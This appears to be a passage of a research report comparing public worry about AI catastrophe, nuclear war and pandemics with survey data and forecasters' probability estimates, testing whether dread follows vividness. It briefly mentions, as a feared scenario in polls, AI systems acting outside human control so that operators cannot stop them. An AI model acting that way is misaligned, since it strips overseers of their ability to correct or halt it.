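# Public worry about AI catastrophe, nuclear war and pandemics, and how far dread follows vividness rather than probability

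## What is being compared

In August 2025, 55% of American adults named nuclear war among the most likely causes of human extinction, 26% named pandemics, and 16% named robots or artificial intelligence (AI). The figures come from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an online survey in which 1,128 US citizens could each pick up to three causes from a list.

Psychologists study answers like these as risk perception, which means people's own judgement of how dangerous a hazard is, whatever the statistics say. A hazard is a thing or activity that can cause harm, such as a warhead or a virus. The field grew up in the 1970s around dangers like nuclear power and pesticides. One of its ideas, that people dread what they can picture and pay less attention to how likely it is, has passed into everyday argument. People can use this idea to support opposite views about AI. Someone who thinks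 the public fears AI too much can blame films about killer robots, while someone who thinks the public fears it too little can answer that nobody has ever seen an AI disaster, so there is nothing to picture. Because the idea can support both complaints, it has to be stated more exactly before any evidence can count for or against it.

### The three dangers

A nuclear war could involve anything from a few weapons used in one region to thousands exchanged between Russia and the United States, which hold most of the world's warheads. Blast, fire and radiation would kill people in and around the targets. Burning cities could also throw soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cut harvests far from the fighting. Scientists disagree about how large that effect would be, and it largely determines whether a nuclear war could threaten the whole species.

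A pandemic is an epidemic that spreads across continents. Most natural pandemics begin when a pathogen passes from animals to people. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people. An engineered pandemic would be caused by a pathogen that someone had altered to spread more easily, kill more often or get past existing immunity. It could begin with a laboratory leak or a deliberate release.

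"AI catastrophe" covers two different stories. In one, people misuse AI, for example by getting a capable model to help them design a pathogen or shut down a country's power grid. In the other, AI systems act outside human control, and the people who run them cannot stop them. The option on YouGov's list reads "Robots / artificial intelligence", which suggests the second story, though more people may be worried about the first. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, against 33% more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

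The categories also overlap. A pandemic caused by a virus that someone designed with an AI model would also be an AI catastrophe, and a survey respondent given a short list of threats has to choose which category to put it in.

Surveys also differ in the size of the event they ask about. Extinction means that everyone dies, while a catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, and surveys set the minimum share at very different levels. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey on AI and national security by the Institute for Security and Technology, defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths, or about one person in 800. It asked separately about AI operating beyond human control with no way to regain it. COVID-19 killed more than 10 million people by most estimates of excess deaths, so it would count as a catastrophe under this definition, though it came nowhere near causing extinction.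 People asked about extinction and people asked about catastrophe may therefore be thinking of quite different events.

The three dangers differ most in the evidence for estimating how likely they are. Pandemics recur, so epidemiologists can work out rough rates, although the very deadly ones are few and none on record began as a deliberate release.

Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, when the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. The 81 years since then are too short a record to narrow down the yearly chance of nuclear war very much. If that chance had been the same every year, it would have to be above about 3.6% for 81 years without a nuclear war to have had less than a one in twenty chance of happening. A yearly chance of 3% fits the record, and so does one of 0.01%. Over fifty years, a yearly 3% adds up to a 78% chance of war, and a yearly 0.01%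 adds up to 0.5%.

An AI catastrophe has no precedent, so no one can check an estimate of its probability against past cases. Any estimate has to rely on trends in what AI systems can do, smaller failures, and theory about how such systems would behave.

### Likelihood, severity, worry and priority

Headlines about "fear of AI" draw on answers to several different questions. Perceived likelihood is how likely a person thinks a harmful event is. Judged severity is how bad she thinks the event would be if it happened. Worry is how concerned she says she is, and issue priority is how high she ranks the problem among those she wants dealt with.

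YouGov's three-choice list comes closest to measuring perceived likelihood, but it shows only how people rank causes of extinction, not whether they expect extinction. After COVID-19, YouGov found that the largest group of British adults (47%) thought extinction was at least a thousand years away, if it came at all. Someone with that view can still choose "nuclear war" from the list. To measure perceived likelihood directly, a pollster has to ask for a number, and the answers vary so widely that a summary of public belief depends on which statistic is used. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, reports that in its earlier polling of Americans, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while the median (with half the respondents above it and half below) was around 15%.

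How respondents answer also matters. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, asked Americans and Dutch people to write down the top three possible causes of extinction in their own words. Without a list, respondents have to think of AI themselves, so their answers reflect both how likely a danger seems and how quickly it comes to mind. This makes it harder to use the answers to test whether vividness matters.

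In 2023, according to Rethink Priorities, about 17% of Americans picked AI or robots on YouGov's three-choice list. That same year, 46% told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. These results are compatible because the list allows only three answers, while people can be concerned about any number of threats. Someone can be somewhat concerned about AI and still think an asteroid is the more likely threat.

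Thinking a danger is likely is also different from making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll of 3,008 registered US voters by the online magazine The Argument. In the poll, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs attribute this to the danger staying theoretical as long as people see no effect in their own lives. That is close to an argument from vividness, and it may be right. But people may also leave AI out because the danger seems far away or because they doubt that a government can do anything about it.

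Judging whether a worry is irrational requires considering the severity of the event as well as its probability. A 1% chance of an event that kills all 8 billion people has an expected toll of 80 million deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of deaths), while a 10% chance of an event that kills 10 million has an expected toll of 1 million. Someone who worries more about the less likely event may still be weighing probability correctly.

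### What vividness means

The social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross gave the usual definition of vividness in 1980. Information is vivid to the extent that it is emotionally interesting, concrete and image-provoking, and close in time, in space or to the senses. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) lists the ways experimenters have varied it, such as comparing a picture with no picture, a personal story with statistics, or concrete words with abstract ones. Other researchers use "vividness" for a trait, a person's ability to picture things in the mind. When the subject is a danger, the word means how readily that danger calls up concrete and emotionally striking images.

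This definition of vividness is flawed because emotional interest and mental images are a reader's responses to a message, not features of it. *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, a study of terrorist propaganda, repeats this criticism from earlier work. The flaw matters for claims about fear, since "vividness stirs people up" is true by definition if an experimenter calls a message vivid because it stirred people up. The propaganda study instead defines vividness as how specific a message is about people, what they do, where they do it and what comes of it. It illustrates this with an older experiment in which some readers saw the phrase "an increase in the probability of an accident" and others "a high risk of bloody, bone-crushing accidents". The second phrase is more specific, but it also makes a stronger claim about probability, since a chance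 can increase and remain tiny. A reader who was more alarmed by it might have been responding to the odds.

Physical features of an image are easier to vary cleanly. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, a paper on how people judge innocent victims, describes earlier research in which moving versions of emotional material produced stronger reported emotion than still versions, along with more arousal as measured by skin conductance and heart rate. Researchers can tell whether an image moves without asking viewers how they feel, so these experiments can show that vivid material raises emotion without assuming it. However, a rise in emotion while watching a clip is different from a lasting fear of nuclear war.

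Nisbett and Ross's features do not put the three dangers in an obvious order. People have seen photographs of Hiroshima and decades of films about nuclear war, but for most of them it is remote in time and place. A pandemic is close in every respect, since nearly every adult alive has been through one, yet masks and closed schools do not look much like the end of humanity. AI catastrophe has plenty of concrete images, almost all from fiction. A researcher who wants to rank the dangers by vividness therefore has to measure vividness separately from worry, for instance by asking people what comes to mind and how strongly. Nuclear war's place at the top of the poll does not show that it is the most vivid.

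### The claim in three parts

"Dread follows vividness more than probability" combines three claims: that people misjudge how likely dangers are, that their fear is out of proportion even to their own estimates, and that vividness causes one or both of these errors. The two errors can occur separately, since a person can misjudge a danger's likelihood but fear it in proportion to that estimate, or estimate the likelihood correctly and still fear the danger too much. Both errors might also be real but unrelated to vividness.

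"Dread" here means ordinary fear. Risk researchers also use the word for a group of linked judgements that a hazard is frightening, uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many people at once. That group includes severity, so a high score for dread in this second sense cannot by itself show that people ignore probability.

Showing that people misjudge the likelihood of these dangers requires a benchmark. Evidence that the public's probabilities for the three dangers roughly match the best available estimates in order and size would count against this part of the claim, as would evidence that people's errors run in no consistent direction. For natural pandemics, the historical record can serve as the benchmark. For AI, the only benchmark is other people's forecasts, so a gap between the public and forecasters shows that they disagree but not who is wrong.

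Disproportionate fear is in one way easier to test, because worry is compared with the respondent's own estimates. A researcher asks the same people how likely each danger is, how bad it would be and how much it worries them. This part of the claim would fail if worry rose and fell with likelihood and severity and did not otherwise depend on which danger was named. Separate polls cannot settle the matter, because they do not show whether the worried people are the ones who gave high estimates. There is no exact standard for how much worry a given probability deserves, so the test can only show whether worry rises with the estimates and ranks the dangers in the same order.

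Testing the causal part of the claim requires experiments. Researchers would give two groups the same facts and the same stated probability, make one version more vivid, and compare the groups' estimates and fears. Finding no difference would count against the claim. The largest body of roughly similar evidence is about persuasion. Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than plain ones. This is a modest effect. About 62% of the people who got the vivid message ended up above the average of those who got the plain one, compared with 50% if vividness made no difference. Findings in this literature are also mixed, since some single experiments found no effect and others found that vivid details distracted people from the argument. The research covers attitudes towards products, health advice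 and other topics, so it supports a claim about dread of catastrophe only indirectly.

Because of the word "more", the claim as people usually state it would be false if vividness affected fear but mattered less than perceived likelihood.

Real events tend to change a danger's vividness and its probability together, which makes it hard to tell which one people are responding to. YouGov found that the share of Britons naming nuclear war among the most likely causes of extinction rose from 43% in January 2022 to 61% after Russia invaded Ukraine, while the figures for other causes hardly moved. War footage and talk of nuclear threats made the danger more vivid, but a nuclear-armed state was also at war, so someone considering only the probability might have raised their estimate too.

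COVID-19 makes a better test, because it was about as vivid as a pandemic can be for the people who lived through it. In YouGov's *Brits agree with Donald Trump* (2016), 27% of Britons named a pandemic as a likely cause of extinction. In January 2022, two years into the pandemic, the figure was 30% (YouGov, 2022). If memorable images alone drove these answers, the figure would probably have risen more. The comparison is loose, because the wording of the two questions may differ. COVID-19 also taught people that a pandemic can reach every country without causing extinction, which could have lowered the figure while the images raised it.

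Even a strong correlation between vivid images and fear would not show which causes the other. People who already fear something think about it more, read more about it and picture it in more detail. If making a danger easier to picture did not change people's fear, but frightening them made their images sharper, the claim that vividness causes fear would have cause and effect reversed.

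## What surveys find about worry over AI, nuclear war and pandemics

In each of five surveys between 2023 and 2025, respondents judged all three risks, and nuclear war came first, pandemics second and AI third. The figures for AI are much less stable than this ranking, ranging from 4% to 46%, and both extremes come from polls of Americans in April 2023.

YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens to rate nine possible causes of extinction one at a time, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Jamie Elsey and David Moss of Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults to choose the single most likely cause of extinction, and 4% chose AI (*US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, 2023).

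That September the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a foreign-policy think tank, asked 3,242 US adults which of five threats to humanity concerned them most. Council staff members El Baz and Park report the answers in *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad* (2023). For *British public perception of existential risks* (2024), Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults what would be most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and gave them three blank spaces instead of a list. The fifth survey is YouGov's three-choice list of August 2025.

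| Survey | Respondents | Question | Nuclear | Pandemic | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, April 2023 | 1,000 US citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that this will end humanity | 66% | 53% | 46% |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Most likely cause of extinction, one choice | 42% | 8% | 4% |
| El Baz and Park, September 2023 | 3,242 US adults | Most concerning threat to humanity, one choice | 37% | 16% | 14% |
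| Elsey and Moss, July–August 2024 | 1,452 British adults | Three most likely causes of extinction, in own words | 42% | 37% | 9% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | 1,128 US citizens | Most likely causes of extinction, up to three choices | 55% | 26% | 16% |

The British nuclear figure also covers other weapons of mass destruction but leaves out people who wrote only "war". Including those people brings the total to 75%.

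In every row, the figure for nuclear war is higher than the figure for AI, from about one and a half times to about ten times as high. The order of pandemics and AI is less certain. The Chicago Council found them two points apart, with a sampling error of plus or minus two points. Climate change also ranked above AI in all five surveys, and in Britain it ranked above nuclear weapons too, at 58%.

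### Why the formats disagree

The level of worry a poll finds depends partly on whether people rate each danger or choose only one. If everyone in a country worried about both nuclear war and AI, but thought nuclear war slightly more likely to end humanity, AI would score 100% in the first kind of poll and 0% in the second, and both results would be correct. Real respondents are less uniform, but in YouGov's 2023 poll one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine possible causes of human extinction, including an alien invasion and a worldwide inability to have children. Another 17% were not even somewhat concerned about any of them.

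The limit on how many dangers people can choose can't fully explain why AI ranks low on these lists. In August 2025, YouGov let respondents pick up to three causes, and those who gave an answer picked about 2.3 on average (the percentages add up to 208, and 10% said they didn't know). Many respondents could therefore have added AI but didn't. They may have thought it a possible cause but not one of the most likely.

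Party differences do clearly depend on whether a survey asks about AI alone or makes people choose among dangers, though. In the Chicago Council survey, 22% of Republicans but only 7% of Democrats named AI as the most concerning threat. Respondents could choose only one threat, and half of the Democrats chose climate change, compared with 9% of the Republicans. When YouGov had people rate AI by itself in 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned that it would end humanity. (Liberals and Democrats are not quite the same people, but they overlap heavily.) Republicans were still ahead on the 2025 list, at 18% to 12%.

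When people can choose only a limited number of entries from a list, each extra entry can take answers away from AI even if nobody's view of AI has changed. RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. YouGov's 2025 list has eleven named causes, including the bees dying out and a zombie apocalypse.

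Asking people to answer from memory lowers the AI figure further. Elsey and Moss compare their British answers with what Britons had picked from YouGov's list in 2023. (The 17% who chose AI or robots from that list were British, not American.)

| Cause | Picked from YouGov's list, 2023 | Written from memory, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemic | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 20% | 25% |
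| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 42% |
| AI | 17% | 9% |

Most figures should be higher in the right-hand column, because nearly everyone filled in all three blanks, while YouGov's respondents picked about two causes each. The figure for nuclear war is lower, but many people wrote "war" without mentioning weapons, and Elsey and Moss counted those answers separately. AI is the only danger in the table whose share fell by about half without a similar explanation.

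Elsey and Moss offer two explanations. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until somebody suggests it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out because it sounds silly, until seeing it on a pollster's list makes it a respectable answer. If AI doesn't come to mind, the low figure fits the idea that dread follows vividness, because AI lacks the main thing that is supposed to make a danger frightening. If people are embarrassed to mention AI, the low figure is little evidence of what they picture.

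There is a little evidence on whether embarrassment keeps people from admitting they think AI extinction is likely. People who won't admit to an unpopular view may still report it honestly in others. In their 2023 poll, Elsey and Moss asked Americans what percentage of their fellow citizens thought AI extinction at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, while 9% of respondents said they held the view themselves. The gap is in the direction one would expect if some people were hiding their opinion, but it is small, and people may simply be bad at guessing what others think. Elsey and Moss don't claim to know which explanation is right.

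Naming a danger also seems to raise concern about it. In its 2023 poll, YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without mentioning a cause, and 43% were very or somewhat concerned. When it then asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66% were concerned. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a specific event, such as extinction by nuclear weapons, more probable than a broader event that includes it, such as extinction from any cause.

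The label doesn't fit perfectly, since the rule applies to probabilities and YouGov had asked about concern. Some respondents were probably thinking of how terrible a nuclear war would be even if most people survived. The evidence is also much weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI's 46% is only three points above the general figure, about the size of the poll's margin of error. In a separate poll, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so logically that figure should be at least as high as the one for AI. It was slightly lower, though the two polls took place at different times.

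The answer format may matter as well as the name. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 US citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and asked them to tick all that applied. "Cautious" got 54% and "concerned" got 47%. The share who ticked "concerned" was about the same as the share of Americans who had told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about AI killing everyone. The two figures are probably similar because people who see a scale from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned" often choose "somewhat" without feeling much, since it is implausible that nearly all concern about AI is concern about extinction.

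YouGov found the same level of concern about extinction by AI, 46%, with and without earlier questions about the risks of AI. Its first poll on the subject, of 20,810 US adults in April 2023, asked about extinction after one question on machines overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics complained that these questions would frighten people. YouGov then ran the nine-cause poll without them, and with an option to call extinction by AI impossible.

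### Worry about AI in 2026

The question about AI ending the human race is the best measure of change over time, because YouGov has repeated it. In November 2023, 43% of people were very or somewhat concerned, slightly down from April (YouGov, 2023). In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, and 44% of conservatives, down one point from 2023.

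The views of a large part of the country had not changed in three years. Roughly a quarter of American adults call themselves liberal, so a 19-point rise among them would lift the national figure by only about five points if nobody else changed. The size of the national change depends on how much moderates changed their views.

Other polls that month produced more alarming headlines. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico, a political news outlet, on 13–15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added these together, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* repeats its summary that 63% say AI could destroy humanity one day. The largest of the three groups chose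 "moderate". Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred could reasonably call that a moderate risk, given what is at stake, and would count towards the 63%.

The 17% who answered "almost certain" are harder to explain away. But Elsey and Moss note that 17% of Americans had already called extinction by AI "very likely" in YouGov's poll of April 2023. "Almost certain" is a stronger phrase, so people may have become more convinced since then. Or about one person in six may pick the most extreme answer available.

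Quinnipiac University Poll reported the highest number at the end of September, when 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The 38% who were very concerned were about twice the 18% or 19% in YouGov's 2023 polls. Some of that difference may reflect a real rise in worry, but the wording also differed. YouGov asked whether AI *will* cause the end of the human race, and it is much easier to agree that something could potentially threaten survival. Quinnipiac also asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The answers hardly changed, with 53% saying more harm in September.

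The poll's timing may have raised these numbers. Public First collected answers while warnings from current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were in the headlines, so the poll can't show whether the worry will last.

Quinnipiac's 73% and the 66% who were concerned about nuclear weapons in 2023 also don't show that worry about AI has overtaken worry about nuclear war, because the questions were worded differently and asked at different times. If Americans had been asked in 2026 whether nuclear weapons could potentially threaten human survival, the figure might have been well above 73%. Ranking AI against other dangers requires asking the same people the same question about each.

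Chapman University's annual survey of American fears compares many fears, though mostly of things short of extinction. The 2026 edition used answers from the spring, before the September headlines. AI reached the top ten for the first time, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third and fear of AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, while fear of Iran using nuclear weapons ranked near the bottom of the top 25.

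This ranking doesn't prove that Americans fear AI more than nuclear weapons, because fear of another world war came second, and it is hard to imagine a third world war without thinking of nuclear weapons. Chapman splits nuclear danger by country and AI danger by the kind of harm, so the ranking compares only parts of each danger. The year before, fear of AI replacing people at work was nearly as common as fear of a Russian nuclear attack, in a survey that didn't make respondents choose between them. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 53.7% were afraid or very afraid of Russia using nuclear weapons, 52.3% of biological warfare, 49.2% of AI replacing people at work, and only 19.3% of catching seasonal flu.

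Survey results differ on whether people who use AI more also worry about it more. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never did. Chapman's 2026 survey found that heavy users were less afraid of AI. Age may explain some of the difference, since younger people tended to take up the tools first, and in 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction by AI, compared with 30% of those over 65. Another possible reason is that Chapman's AI questions deal with politics, work and relationships. Worry about nuclear weapons varied little with age or use of AI tools.

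Surveys also disagree about how closely worry over AI follows party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a September poll for *The Economist*, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. In the same week, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that views did not closely follow age or party. Public First's results fall in between. On both the left and the right, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 26% on the left and 17% on the right saw a significant risk.

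AI also ranks well behind nuclear war outside the United States. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries for their top three causes of extinction, between 9% and 16% included AI, while between 53% and 65% included nuclear war. In Britain, where a similar question dates back to 2016, AI started at 5%. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) describes a sudden ten-point rise after six years of tracking, in the year ChatGPT became famous and AI researchers began to warn publicly about extinction. The American figure of 16% in August 2025 is close to Britain's after that rise. The American figure predates the warnings of 2026, so it can't show whether they moved AI up the list.

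The *Munich Security Index* offers a broader comparison. It is published by the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting on defence and foreign policy, and the consultancy Kekst CNC. The 2026 edition covers 32 risks in 11 countries (the G7 members, Brazil, China, India and South Africa). About 1,000 people in each country answer five questions about each risk: how big it is overall, whether it is growing, how bad the damage would be, how soon it might come and how well prepared their country is. The index adds up the average answers.

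The top concerns in the G7 were cyber-attacks, economic or financial crisis and disinformation from enemies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Threats Lead G7 Risk Index, Disinformation Ranks Third* (2026). *New threat hierarchy*, from the trade publication Brandsit, reports that autonomous robots and AI climbed twelve places in five years. Fear of the coronavirus pandemic was falling during that time, but this accounts for at most one of those places. The index is a poor guide to fear of extinction because its severity question asks about damage in the respondent's own country, as Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) shows. Its total also combines five different judgements, so it can't show whether people are responding to likelihood or to something else.

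### How worry compares with likelihood and priority

In its 2023 poll, YouGov came closer to separating concern from perceived likelihood by asking the same people how likely each cause was to end humanity and how concerned they were about it.

| Cause | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
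| AI | 44% | 46% |
| Worldwide inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

With one exception, the two columns are within five points of each other. If fear of nuclear weapons or AI had little to do with how likely people think those threats are, the columns should differ more, so this is evidence against a strong version of the claim that dread ignores probability. The exception is an act of God, which many more people expected than worried about. Believers may regard such an ending as deserved or even welcome, or see no point in worrying about something they can't prevent.

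Asteroids are a second, smaller exception. YouGov's respondents rated an asteroid impact a more likely cause of extinction than AI, as Elsey and Moss point out, but only 37% were concerned about an asteroid, compared with 46% about AI. Surveys that asked people to choose one threat show the same pattern. More people chose an asteroid than AI when Elsey and Moss asked for the most likely cause of extinction, but when the Chicago Council asked for the most concerning threat, 14% chose AI and hardly anyone chose an asteroid. Something other than perceived likelihood must be raising concern about AI or lowering concern about asteroids. I doubt that it is vividness, because an asteroid impact is at least as easy to picture as an AI catastrophe. People may worry more about AI because it could do a great deal of harm without killing everyone, or because it seems closer in time.

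The close match in the other rows may also be misleading. Elsey and Moss argue that people can take "how concerned are you?" to mean how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. If many of YouGov's respondents took it to mean "how probable", the columns match only because those respondents answered the same question twice.

In April 2023, Elsey and Moss asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. Although the question covered far more than extinction, 72% said they worried only a little or not at all. Another 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. Yet that same month, nearly half the country told pollsters they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Daily worry may be higher now, after three more years of headlines about AI.

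Answers about likelihood depend heavily on the period asked about. In the same poll, 9% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50 years. A YouGov question that month set no time limit, and 44% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely. Some of that 44% may have been thinking of a future centuries away, which would be a good reason not to worry about it.

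The probabilities people give are also hard to interpret. In Rethink Priorities' earlier polling, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was only about 1%. Taken at face value, 15% is nearly the risk of dying in one round of Russian roulette, and most people who believed it would surely be worried. So few were worried that many of these estimates may not be beliefs in the ordinary sense. Few people have had a reason to work out a probability for extinction before a pollster asks for one, and people often say 50% when they mean that they have no idea. But if the estimates are sincere, people would be worrying too little for the odds they themselves give, which is the opposite of the error that critics of AI alarm usually describe.

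In the poll that Jain presents, from May and June 2026, voters who expected AI to cause human extinction seem to have been hardly any more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue. Of all voters, 27% expected extinction, 6% put AI among their top two issues, and only about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI that high, against between 5% and 6% of other voters. Because the published figures are rounded, the 2% is uncertain by about a point either way, and the true difference could be larger or could vanish. Most of the voters who ranked AI in their top two did not think extinction likely, and presumably had jobs or something else in mind.

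Another result in the poll gives some support to Jain and Yank-Jacobs's explanation that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but made an exception for software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. However, this result concerns jobs, and exposure to job losses doesn't make extinction easier to see.

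People can want action on AI even when it is a low priority for them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Respondents give up little by supporting a rule when asked about it directly, but to rank AI among their top two priorities, they have to leave out something like the cost of living.

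## How likely experts and forecasters think each catastrophe is

Critics who call public worry disproportionate are comparing it with some estimate of the danger. The most convenient estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, because its participants judged AI, nuclear war and pandemics on the same terms. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. It ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?* notes, so the AI figures are out of date.

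The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years away. The experts included 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks and 12 on nuclear weapons, according to Vox's *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast*. Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their forecasts. A catastrophe meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years (over 800 million people today), and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people being left.

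The table gives the median answers for 2100. The AI figures are from Hadshar, who wrote up that part of the tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* is the source of the nuclear figures, and its *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* is the source of most of the pathogen figures. The expert figures for each danger come from specialists in it.

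| Danger | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters put the probability of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen at 1%, and the biological experts put it at 0.85%. Of these comparisons, this is the one where the two groups were closest and the only one where the superforecasters were more worried. Their estimates for extinction by an engineered pathogen differed by a factor of 100. The obvious difference between the two risks is that there is a long record of natural pandemics and none of engineered ones.

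### Counting epidemics

To estimate the yearly probability of a very deadly pandemic, epidemiologists work out what share of the people alive at the time each past epidemic killed, and how often epidemics of each size have occurred. They then fit a curve to the largest ones to calculate the chance of an even larger one. Statisticians call this extreme value theory. *Using Extreme Value Theory Approaches to Forecast the Probability of Outbreak* applies it to monthly flu cases in a Chinese province and argues that it can extrapolate reliably beyond the observed data.

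Extrapolating to a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity is much harder. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 2.5% of the people then alive, and no pandemic has been as deadly in the century since, so a rough rate for pandemics of that size is 1% a year. One that killed 10% would be four times as large. If it is also four times as rare, the yearly chance is 0.25%, or about 18% over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100. If it is sixteen times as rare, the total is about 5%. There have been too few very large epidemics to tell which assumption is right.

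A longer record doesn't settle how likely a pandemic is to kill more than a tenth of humanity either. The Black Death probably did so in the 14th century. One such pandemic in a thousand years implies a 0.1% chance each year, or about 7.5% by 2100.

All three results are well above the forecasters' 1%. The forecasters may still be right, since antibiotics can now treat plague and vaccine makers can respond to a new virus within a year. But how far to lower the estimate for modern medicine is a matter of judgement, as is how far to raise it for air travel and crowded livestock. Even for pandemics, the danger with the best data, reasonable methods produce estimates that differ several-fold.

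### Counting near-misses

The tournament's forecasters disagreed about how many nuclear catastrophes had already happened. Most said zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted any hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether the two bombings count separately. That implies a yearly chance of 1.3% or 2.6%, and a 64% or 87% chance of at least one more use by 2100. Still others excluded the bombings because they came at the end of a world war, and so also counted zero. Some who started from zero used the "rule of three", a shortcut that puts the highest plausible yearly chance at three divided by the number of years without the event. This gives almost the same upper limit as the 3.6% calculated earlier for nuclear war.

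There are more near-misses to count. In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* listed 21 close calls and 22 accidents with nuclear weapons between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The close calls averaged one every three years. Multiplying that rate by the chance that a close call ends in war gives a yearly probability of war.

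Nobody knows how likely each close call was to end in war, though, and the answer depends almost entirely on that number. If each had a 1% chance and they keep coming at the same rate, the chance of nuclear war by 2100 is about 23%. If each had a 10% chance, it is about 94%. All 21 ended safely, but that doesn't rule out the 10% figure, which would still have left about a one in nine chance of getting through them all. People can read the same record as evidence of luck or of working safeguards. In the tournament, forecasters with higher estimates tended to give the Cold War near-misses more weight. They also noted that governments may be keeping some incidents secret.

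A nuclear war also might not kill 800 million people. Many forecasters thought that a toll of that size would require either hundreds of weapons aimed at cities or a nuclear winter, which is severe cooling caused by soot. Some believed that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Modellers can test their predictions only against imperfect stand-ins such as volcanic eruptions, and some forecasters suspected that researchers who campaign for arms control had let their politics influence the models. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that this dispute explains why the estimates of superforecasters and nuclear experts differed by a factor of only two for catastrophe but seven for extinction.

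Surveying more specialists hasn't narrowed the range of estimates. In a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk, experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5%. According to Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, this was half the public's estimate and well above the superforecasters'. The experts thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely route to one, but attributed only 26% of the risk to it.

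The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports "an extraordinary level of uncertainty" about how a crisis would escalate. It attributes this mainly to deep disagreement about escalation, including which paths are most likely and whether anyone could control a war after the first nuclear weapon went off.

### AI and the argument from lack of precedent

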